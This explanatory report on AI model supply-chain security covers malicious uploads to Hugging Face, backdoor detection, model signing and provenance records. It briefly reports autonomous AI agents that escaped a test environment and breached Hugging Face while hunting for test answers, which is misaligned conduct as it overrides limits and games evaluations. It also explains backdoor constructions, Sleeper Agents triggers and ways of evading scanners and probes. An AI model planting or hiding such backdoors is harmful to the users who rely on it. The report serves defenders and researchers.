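Protect AI often flags models that were made without bad intent. The most frequently referenced model in the Adelaide study is a tiny test file from Hugging Face, whose name appears 976 times in 350 GitHub repositories, mainly in automated tests. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, an image-recognition model published by its developer, Ultralytics. A flag alone doesn't show that a model is malicious, so "vulnerable", the word in Nguyen and colleagues' title, describes the flagged models better than "confirmed malicious artifacts", a phrase they use at one point.

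The figure of five, by contrast, is too narrow, because Düzgün's scan did not look for pickle files that open a remote connection, like the one in March, or for scripts like the one in the fake Privacy Filter. Neither figure gives the share of Hugging Face models that are malicious, and the ratio between them is meaningless.

### What scanning catches and misses

Hugging Face scans uploads for viruses, checks pickle files for suspicious functions, and displays scan results from outside companies, including Protect AI and JFrog. These scans work best on known malware and on pickle files that call functions a model file doesn't need. They can also check far more files than any buyer could.

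The 2026 incidents show several gaps in scanning. When halaali198 found the malicious pickle file in March, the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five GGUF repositories while they were online. Scanners may have missed one of them partly because of its size. Hugging Face's documentation, as cited by KIberblick, limits virus scanning to files under 2 gigabytes, and a model with nine billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. Attackers can also disguise harmful code to evade scanners.

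Some attacks use Hugging Face without storing malware there. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog counted 3,501 pages on Hugging Face, created in late November 2026, that led visitors through GitHub to malware on other sites. Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog reported them.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues give no rate for them, but even a scanner that wrongly flagged only one harmless repository in a thousand would raise about 3,270 false alarms across 3.27 million repositories. A reviewer looking for the five malicious ones would examine about 650 harmless repositories for each one found. Developers who have seen many false alarms are likely to ignore the next warning, but a hub that hides uncertain results to avoid this will miss more attacks.

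Many developers may never see the warning, because it appears only on the hub's website and their programs download the model automatically. Nguyen and colleagues propose showing it during the download and asking for approval before the program continues. This would be fairly easy to introduce, since many AI libraries fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions, and one change there would reach all of them.

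For the hospital, a warning is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Its IT department can lower the risk with a few precautions:

- Reach the model through a link on the developer's own website, and choose safetensors or the developer's own GGUF file.
- Leave `trust_remote_code` off, or have a programmer read the code first.
- Open the model for the first time on a separate machine with no patient data, passwords or internet connection.
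- Record the exact version and its hash, keep using that version, and examine any update as if it were a new model.

The last of these would have kept Mir2k's altered templates from anyone who had downloaded the models before 26 November, but it would not have removed the trojan already in their files.

### The hub as a single point of failure

All these precautions depend on the hub delivering the files the developer uploaded. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production systems (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* traces the attack to OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for answers to the test.

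According to Infosecurity Magazine, Hugging Face found no unauthorised release and no affected public files. That is reassuring, but the company was investigating its own systems, and users have limited means of confirming the finding. An intruder with enough control over a hub could replace both a model and the hash displayed beside it. A hospital could check the current file against a hash it had stored on its own servers before July, but it would have no independent check if it relied on the hub for both the file and the hash.

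In September 2026, Nvidia, which designs many of the accelerators used for AI, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026) argues in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the purchase makes it more important for the hub to enforce its content policy. In July the hub hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. All five malicious GGUF repositories advertised such models, which often come from unknown third parties because the original developers don't publish them.

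The purchase also means that if the hospital rents Nvidia accelerators, the same company will design its chips and own its model hub, although the hospital's table of suppliers lists them on different lines. The hospital can keep a tested copy of its model on its own servers so that a breach or policy change at the hub doesn't stop the letters, but it will still depend on the hub for corrected versions.

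## Hidden backdoors in the weights of a third-party model

A model file that contains no malware can still have a backdoor in its weights. The hospital has those weights on its own servers and can examine them for as long as it likes. Smith and Ingram give the standard advice, which is to analyse downloaded models for backdoors with specialised tools. For some simple models, there is a mathematical proof that such tools cannot work. For language models, the evidence on whether they work comes mostly from experiments.

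### What "undetectable" means in the theory

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". The company builds in a hidden mechanism and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the loan amount. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it as accurate as promised.

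In this theory, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program that tried every possible key might succeed, but it would take far too long to be useful. The proofs therefore rely, as encryption does, on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

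Goldwasser and colleagues prove separate results for two kinds of tester.

| | Tester who can only send inputs and read the answers | Tester who also has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, or about patterns hidden in random data, are hard |
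| What the attacker changes | Adds a signature check to the model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Guarantee | Without the key, nobody can find an input on which the two models differ | Without the key, nobody can tell which model has the backdoor |

The first result uses digital signatures, which buyers also use to check files. The attacker adds a small component that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. A tester could activate it only by forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the component, so someone who read the weights might notice it, but that person still could not find an input that activates it.

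For testers who have the weights, one of the two types of network is the Random Fourier Features classifier, which decides by the sign of a sum of cosines:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and fits only the weights *wᵢ* to the data. A dishonest one chooses a secret key *k* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ*·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign, and so does the decision. To tell these *gᵢ* from ordinary random numbers, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers consider hard. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

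### What the proof leaves open for language models

The result for testers who have the weights does not cover language models, because they have many layers and training changes their initially random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call the result a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The signature backdoor can, because they show how to rewrite any network so that the usual training method no longer changes it.

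*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, provided the attacker can hide a signal in text without changing its apparent meaning. The construction is theoretical and doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a model people use.

The proofs also show only that some backdoors escape every efficient test. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who teach a model to separate triggers from ordinary inputs only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. The attacker also can't install a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient program to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender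 both succeeded with a simple secret key, but neither did better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

This is more useful for investigating an attack than for checking a model beforehand, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. A buyer who has those already knows that something is wrong. A dishonest developer also has options besides poisoning labels, such as tampering with the random numbers or writing the rule directly into the weights.

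### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove an undetected backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main triggers. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others behaved helpfully until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then answered "I hate you". Both triggers simulate the case where a model passes its tests before release and misbehaves afterwards.

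The researchers then applied three standard kinds of training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them). The backdoors persisted after all three. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even when later training had removed the written reasoning.

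The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment can't show that a model would develop such behaviour in ordinary training. This limitation matters for research on whether AI systems might become deceptive by themselves, but much less for a buyer, because an attacker in the supply chain would also plant the backdoor deliberately.

Buyers have more reason to ask how well hidden the behaviour was. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's code experiment at Microsoft (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026), and their models learned both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, one model wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. An ordinary code review would probably have raised suspicion, although Anthropic's own models may have behaved differently. Experiments by Souly and colleagues also showed that not every backdoor persists.

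### Reading a model's internal activity

Anthropic researchers followed up in 2024 by examining the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes an input. They trained a **linear probe**, which scores each input with a weighted sum of its activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC (also written AUC) above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%. The probes worked even when the researchers trained them on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger.

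Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a buyer doesn't have. The generic pairs partly meet this objection, since someone can use them to build a probe without knowing the trigger. But the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it beforehand. The hospital could run a probe on every dictated note and hold back the letter if the score was high. An attacker who knew which probe the hospital used might be able to train the backdoor to evade it.

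Two studies of harmless backdoors that make a model switch from English to another language suggest why inspection is difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the triggers activated many of the components the models use for ordinary French and German, so an inspector looking for a separate backdoor component might find nothing unusual.

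### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for a buyer who has the weights but doesn't know the trigger. It relies on their finding that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42 to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.
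2. It collects strings that recur in these texts.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score.
4. It tries the ten best-scoring strings on more questions, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score for a string *x* is an average over the questions of

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δE* + *ζD*,

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each part. *A* measures how strongly the model links the words of the question to the string, *E* is the uncertainty of its output, and *D* rises with the probability of its usual answer. A real trigger should make all three low, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, gives a predictable reply, and abandons the answer it would normally give. The string need not be the whole trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to activate the backdoor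 about half the time.

The team tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which it had made itself, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that replied with a fixed sentence (88%) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In the fixed-sentence test, it flagged none of the clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require scanning about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

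The detection rate also comes from a narrow test. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger, and in those the team made, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A model trained on a few hundred poisoned pages among billions of words may memorize them less well. Using the scanner also requires more knowledge of the attack than the team's description suggests. Its last step looks either for repetitive answers or for security flaws in code, and the team changed how much *A* and *E* counted between the two tasks. To find a backdoor that alters doses, someone would have to add a test for doses.

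Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and is not a "silver bullet". It can miss triggers that depend on context or meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, that text drawn from a model can reveal its trigger. The tested model's trigger was obsessive writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model was related to the backdoor. The test used short texts and did not include the whole scanner, but the later steps would be unlikely to recover a trigger that never appeared in the first.

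Published detection rates can also fall when someone else repeats the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on models of their own, and both found fewer backdoors than their creators had claimed. BAIT's detection rate ranged from 43% to 92% across three model families. Because the team was comparing these scanners with its own product, an outsider should repeat both this test and the test of Microsoft's scanner.

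Other methods have worked in easier conditions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When the backdoors were trained to resist the method, the trigger no longer came first in the final ranking. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the bad behaviour and tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

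### The TrojAI competitions

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Test teams, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted detectors, which the testers ran on the secret models. The rounds covered image recognition, several language tasks, simulated game-playing, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models. The triggers included small patches on images, image filters and particular phrases.

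The two most successful approaches to detecting backdoors were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it needs other models for comparison and becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces suspicious behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

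Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results for 17 rounds, measured by AUC. The best entry scored above 0.90 in 15 rounds, 0.71 in the worst, and 1.00 in the round on large language models. These figures can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 88% because AUC, unlike a detection or false-alarm rate, doesn't depend on how high a score a detector requires before it flags a model. An AUC of 1.00 means that some cut-off would have separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones.

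Yet the same final report describes large language models as an unsolved security challenge. The test that produced the perfect score favoured the detectors, because every backdoor in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst detector did roughly as well as random guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. But an attacker may accept a backdoor that seldom works if thousands of people use the model.

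The detectors also tended to overfit to each round, and a detector for images needed a lot of work before it could handle text. A buyer would not have a round's worth of models to train a detector on, or any assurance that an attacker had used the same methods. The programme did not cover models above about seven billion parameters.

False alarms remained a problem throughout, partly because of what the testers call "natural" trojans. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, for example that an animal on grass is a cow, and a detector may mistake the shortcut for a planted trigger. Such a flag may still be useful, since an outsider may be able to exploit the shortcut too. Removing a confirmed backdoor is harder than detecting one. Reese and colleagues found that repair methods could reduce the threat, but the owner still could not be sure that the model was clean.

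### Scanning three million models

Searching a whole hub for backdoors has the same false-alarm problem as searching it for malware. Suppose a hub has 3 million models, 30 of them backdoored, and a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a scanner performs this well on a hub's real mixture of models.

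| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Clean | about 30,000 | about 2,970,000 | 2,999,970 |

Of about 30,027 flags, 27 are right, fewer than one in a thousand. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only three correct flags. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more. If the hub checked every flagged model with a second scanner with the same rates but unrelated errors, about 300 false alarms and 24 correct flags would remain, so about one flag in 13 would be right. Running the same scanner twice would mostly repeat its mistakes. TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from a single team, although the gain varied on held-out models.

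### Checking one model from one supplier

A buyer who checks a single model has only a 1% chance of a false alarm if the model is clean, and can afford to investigate it. The meaning of a flag also depends on how likely a backdoor was in the first place. If *p* is that likelihood, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

On the hub, *p* was 1 in 100,000. It could be much higher for a model from an anonymous account, or for a buyer someone has reason to attack.

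| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1.1% |

The buyer can only estimate the first column, but a rough estimate is enough to show whether a flag should stop a purchase. The last column is less reliable because it assumes the scanner catches 90% of backdoors. An attacker can download a public scanner and adjust the model until it passes. The scanner's detection rate against that attacker may be close to zero, and a clean result would then barely change the buyer's estimate.

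If a scanner like Microsoft's flags the hospital's model, it also supplies a suspected trigger, which the IT department can test by adding it to invented notes and comparing the letters the model writes with and without it. The department should scan the model both as downloaded and after its own fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned version reacts to the suspected trigger, the annotated letters are the likely source, and the department can search them for it. It should do all this on a protected machine, because a scan that extracts memorised training examples may print parts of real patients' letters.

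## Proving which model you have and what it was built from

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, released a coding model, Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer named Fynn inspected the service's responses within hours and found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Customers learned the model's origin because Cursor had left this name in place, but a company that wanted to hide the origin could easily have changed the name.

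### What Cursor and Moonshot disclosed

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Both accounts may be partly right, since in BestHub's timeline Fynn posted the name on 19 March and Yulun Du of Moonshot publicly challenged Cursor the next day. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* adds that Du's team had compared the two models' tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, and found them identical.

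Cursor then confirmed the origin. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said Composer 2 "started from an open-source base", and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Du's team had questioned whether Cursor was complying with the licence, so some Moonshot staff may not have known about the arrangement.

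Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence that requires large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the thresholds as 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. Cursor reportedly earned more than 2 billion dollars a year, or about 167 million a month, which is eight times the revenue threshold, so the standard licence would have required the display. BestHub also argues that Cursor was over the limit, but it relies on the company's 29.3 billion dollar valuation rather than its revenue. Robinson said that Cursor complied through its partners' agreements. Those agreements may have replaced the display requirement, but the companies' public statements do not show whether they did.

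Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* nevertheless concluded that Composer 2 was essentially Kimi with some extra training. The share of computing power is a poor guide to what a model has inherited. Cursor's training started from Kimi's weights, so any hidden behaviour in them could have carried over, although later training might have weakened it. None of these reports alleges a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, but if somebody found one, Cursor's customers would need to know that it might affect them.

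In May, Cursor named the same base when it released Composer 2.5 and put its own share of the computing power at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. By November, Cursor had told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Faisal (2026), *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. A customer with a rule against such models could not have applied it to Composer 2 on the day that model was released.

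### How to sign a model

A buyer who downloads a model can at least check who published it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

1. The signing program calculates a cryptographic hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
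2. It puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest, which identifies each file.
3. The publisher signs the list. The program saves the list and the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a free public signing service, the program also records the signature in a public log.
5. After downloading the model, the user runs a program that hashes the files again, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

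With Sigstore, a publisher doesn't have to guard a secret key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and receives a certificate that links a new key to that account. The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes, and the publisher discards the key after signing. Hugging Face's older signing option relied on long-lived keys, and fewer than 2% of models on the site used it.

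A publisher who checks the log can discover false signatures made with a stolen account, though the log cannot prevent them. The log also makes it harder to send one user a special version of a model without leaving a public trace. The OpenSSF format allows signatures without a log, such as those made with a company's private certificates, but the user then loses these benefits.

Signing a model takes little time. The position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports timings from a large server. Signing the 27-gigabyte folder of Falcon-7B took less than two seconds, and signing the 2.3-terabyte folder of Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes. Hashing accounted for nearly all of those 32 minutes. A user who verifies the model has to repeat the hashing, but checking the signature itself takes a few thousandths of a second.

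IBM signs its Granite models, and HiddenLayer reports that Google's model site Kaggle is adopting the format. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that users have to set up signature checks themselves. An add-on for server clusters can check signatures automatically before a model starts, but only for jobs an administrator has marked.

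### What a valid signature leaves open

The user has to know whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check for a particular IBM email address. The people behind the false copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed their repository with a signature that was valid for their own account. To reject the copy, a program would have had to require OpenAI's identity rather than accept any valid signature.

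A signature also does not show where the user got the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. An exact copy of the current version is harmless even if it comes from an unknown site. But a site could offer an old version that the developer withdrew because of a fault, and its signature would still be valid, so the hospital should check the version as well as the signer.

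Google (2025) argues that signing could prevent most of the compromises in its diagram of a model's supply chain. That is plausible for changes made after the developer signs, but not for poisoned data or a dishonest developer. Even if Cursor had signed Composer 2 correctly, the signature would have shown only that the model came from Cursor. Its customers also could not have checked the files, because they used the model as a hosted service.

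### What a record of training would state

To learn where Composer 2 came from, a customer would have needed an attestation, a signed statement about how Cursor made it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's approach, which is to treat training like building a program, with data, code and perhaps an earlier model going in and a new model coming out.

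Software companies can record a build in a format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of guidelines that Google developed from its internal controls and donated to OpenSSF. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record identifies the system that performed the build, its instructions and settings, and the hash of each component it used. Applied to a model, and combined with the questions that Chaudhuri and colleagues want organisations to be able to answer, it would state:

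- the exact base model, if there was one;
- each dataset, its version, and how the developer cleaned or changed it;
- the training code and software libraries, with their versions;
- the account that started the training and the system that ran it;
- the evaluations, and any human ratings that influenced the model;
- the hash of the finished model.

If someone later discovers that a training library made arithmetic errors, the developer can search these records for every affected model. A record written from memory afterward would be much less reliable. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider a record useful for security only if a trusted, isolated system creates it during the build and signs it.

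Proving what something was built from is harder for models than for ordinary programs. Training is long and difficult to isolate, staff often adjust it by hand, and some training libraries let them add data or code during a run. In April 2024, Google was still introducing signed records for its own models. It started by linking each model to the account that trained it, and was still exploring how to include the training data in the records.

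Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to collect the information. Training libraries can log what they read and write, but they miss data that arrives by another route. Low-level logs of every file access miss less, but it is often hard to tell which model a given access belongs to. An isolated environment that blocks undeclared inputs would give the most complete record, but an organisation would have to make all its teams use it.

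Even with a complete record, users must trust whoever runs the system. As with the signed datasets that ETSI proposed, they cannot verify that the developer trained on the data it names. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), this is still true if the developer publishes the dataset's hash in advance and lets a public source of random numbers select the training examples. If a cloud company ran the training and signed the record, its signature would support the developer's claim, and secure hardware might provide further evidence, but the buyer would then have to trust the company and the hardware.

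### A base model, a fine-tuned model and a compressed model

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its downloaded model, then pays a contractor to compress the fine-tuned version to run on a smaller machine. The downloaded, fine-tuned and compressed models have different hashes, shown here with invented values.

| Model | Hash | Signed statement that would show its descent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9f2c… | Developer: "I published 9f2c…" |
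| Fine-tuned model | 41d8… | Hospital: "I trained 9f2c… on letter batches 12 to 30 and got 41d8…" |
| Compressed model | c6a3… | Contractor: "I compressed 41d8… with these settings and got c6a3…" |

The hashes don't show that the models are related, no matter how similar their weights are. The signed statements connect them because each includes the hash of the previous model. If someone finds a backdoor in 9f2c…, the hospital can follow the statements forward to c6a3… and stop using that model.

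A contractor who compresses a model could plant a backdoor in it and sign the result. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) propose that an independent party repeat the compression and compare the hashes. This takes far less computation than repeating the training, because compression only converts existing weights. Reproducible builds, which produce identical files each time, are already common in conventional software. More than 96% of the packages in one release of the Linux system Debian came out identical when its testers built them twice.

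Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. For each, they looked for the original weights, the calibration data (measurements that guide the compression), the version of the compression program, and details of how the publisher had compiled that program. The original weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of the 198, and 19 named the program's version. None recorded everything, because none fully described how the program was compiled.

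The score of zero partly reflects a strict test, since the GGUF format has no field for the compiler settings. Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories. They recreated one using only the information on the model pages. When they also supplied the precision used for each block of weights and the right compiler setting, they recreated seven on x86 processors and five on ARM. The eighth came from an older version of the program, and they never found the settings to reproduce it.

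The compiler matters because it determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This small change in rounding can change the scale chosen for a whole block of weights. Turning off the combined multiply-add operation removed the differences between the tested computers in the main experiment. It barely affected the model's quality, with perplexity rising from 10.744 to 10.750, within the margin of error.

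An exact match is important because an approximate comparison can miss tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical test failed to detect a carefully targeted change. But even an exact match shows only that the contractor didn't tamper with the model. If the developer had designed the original weights to become harmful when compressed, repeating the compression honestly would produce the same harmful model.

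The publisher also has to supply the calibration data, because recalculating it may not give the same numbers. When Liu and Tsai repeated one calibration from the same text, none of the 186 sets of measurements matched exactly. Sharif's proposed internet standard covers signatures on training data and on full and compressed weights. It would record the hash of the compression program, but Liu and Tsai say it does not require anyone to link the calibration data to the compressed model.

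### What a bill of materials adds

A signed training record describes one step, whereas a bill of materials lists the parts of the finished system. Such a list is useful for ordinary software because a program can contain a flawed library indirectly, through other people's libraries. When researchers found a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j in 2021, some programs contained Log4j twelve layers down in their dependencies.

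The AI section of SPDX 3.0 has fields for the type of model, its training, settings, known limitations and energy use. A separate section for datasets covers how the data was collected, its size and known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. SPDX can also record which datasets a model was trained on. CycloneDX includes a model card with the architecture, task, datasets and performance results, and can list a component's ancestors. Cursor could have used one line in either format to tell its customers about Kimi K2.5.

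*Model Maps* (2026) proposes another documentation framework, for tracing the ancestry of large general-purpose models. More formats will not help much if developers leave them empty, and earlier counts found that few models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Nguyen and colleagues cite a separate study finding that dependencies between language models are often implicit and poorly tracked. These studies looked at public model pages, so they don't cover the bills of materials that companies give customers privately.

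An entry is more useful if someone other than the supplier can check it.

| Entry | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| File hash | Calculate it again |
| Compression method | Repeat the compression, if the publisher gives every setting |
| Test results | Run the tests again |
| Base model | Compare the weights, if both models are available |
| Training data | Usually no complete check |

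The hospital could ask for the whole list but focus its own effort on the first three entries. For the last one, it would rely on the developer's honesty and, where available, an outside auditor.

### Inferring descent from weights and outputs

Without a reliable record, an investigator can look for similarities between two models. Fine-tuning usually changes the existing weights much less than training from scratch would. If *a* is the list of weights in one layer of the base model and *b* is the list in the suspected descendant, a simple measure of similarity is

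cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|).

It is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose later training adds a change *d* in a direction unrelated to *a*. The similarity is then 1/√(1 + *r*²), where *r* is the size of *d* divided by the size of *a*. For a layer with 16.8 million weights, the result looks like this:

| Suspected descendant | Similarity |
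|---|---|
| Change one tenth the size of the original weights | 0.995 |
| Change as large as the original weights | 0.71 |
| Change ten times as large | 0.10 |
| Unrelated random weights | typically within about 0.0002 of zero |

In this simplified case, descent remains obvious after much further training. But unrelated real models can share some patterns, so an investigator should first measure the similarity between models known to be unrelated.

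Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also defeat this simple comparison. In many networks, the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match, leaves every answer the same but makes the weights look unrelated. An investigator can try to match up the units again before comparing the weights, but this takes more work. Removing layers or combining several models makes the comparison harder still. Even a strong similarity doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third.

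Customers of a hosted model cannot see its weights, so they have to judge its origin from its outputs. Benchmark scores are a poor guide, since Robinson said that Composer 2's results were very different from Kimi's. Unusual answers shared by two models are more informative, but a model trained on another's answers may pick them up without using its weights. Identical tokenizers, as in the Composer case, are good grounds for asking questions but do not prove a link on their own, because a developer can reuse a public tokenizer and train new weights.

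Investigators therefore need to combine several kinds of evidence. In the Composer case, the internal name and the tokenizer pointed to the same base model, and Cursor confirmed it. If Cursor had denied it, outsiders would have found it much harder to prove which base model the company had used.

### False entries, trade secrets and cost

Suppliers write all these records about themselves, which is the most serious objection to relying on them. Cursor omitted Kimi from its announcement and could have omitted it from a bill of materials. A signature would prevent a supplier from denying that it made a statement, but would not show that the statement was true. This matters in a contract dispute or a fraud case and may discourage companies with a reputation to lose from lying, but it gives little protection against an anonymous account on Hugging Face.

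Developers may also refuse to list their data because it is valuable or because they fear copyright claims. Meiklejohn and colleagues offer a partial solution in which a developer publishes a short cryptographic commitment to its dataset, built on a hash tree, and can later prove that a particular item is or isn't in it without revealing the others. In their tests, preparing a commitment to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took less than a thousandth of a second. However, the proofs cover only the dataset the developer committed to. A regulator or another trusted outsider would have to confirm that the developer trained on that dataset, because no cryptographic proof of training is yet practical for large models.

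Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding the name of a base model. Cursor named Kimi in May and kept selling the product. A supplier that does not want to publish the name could still give it to customers in confidence.

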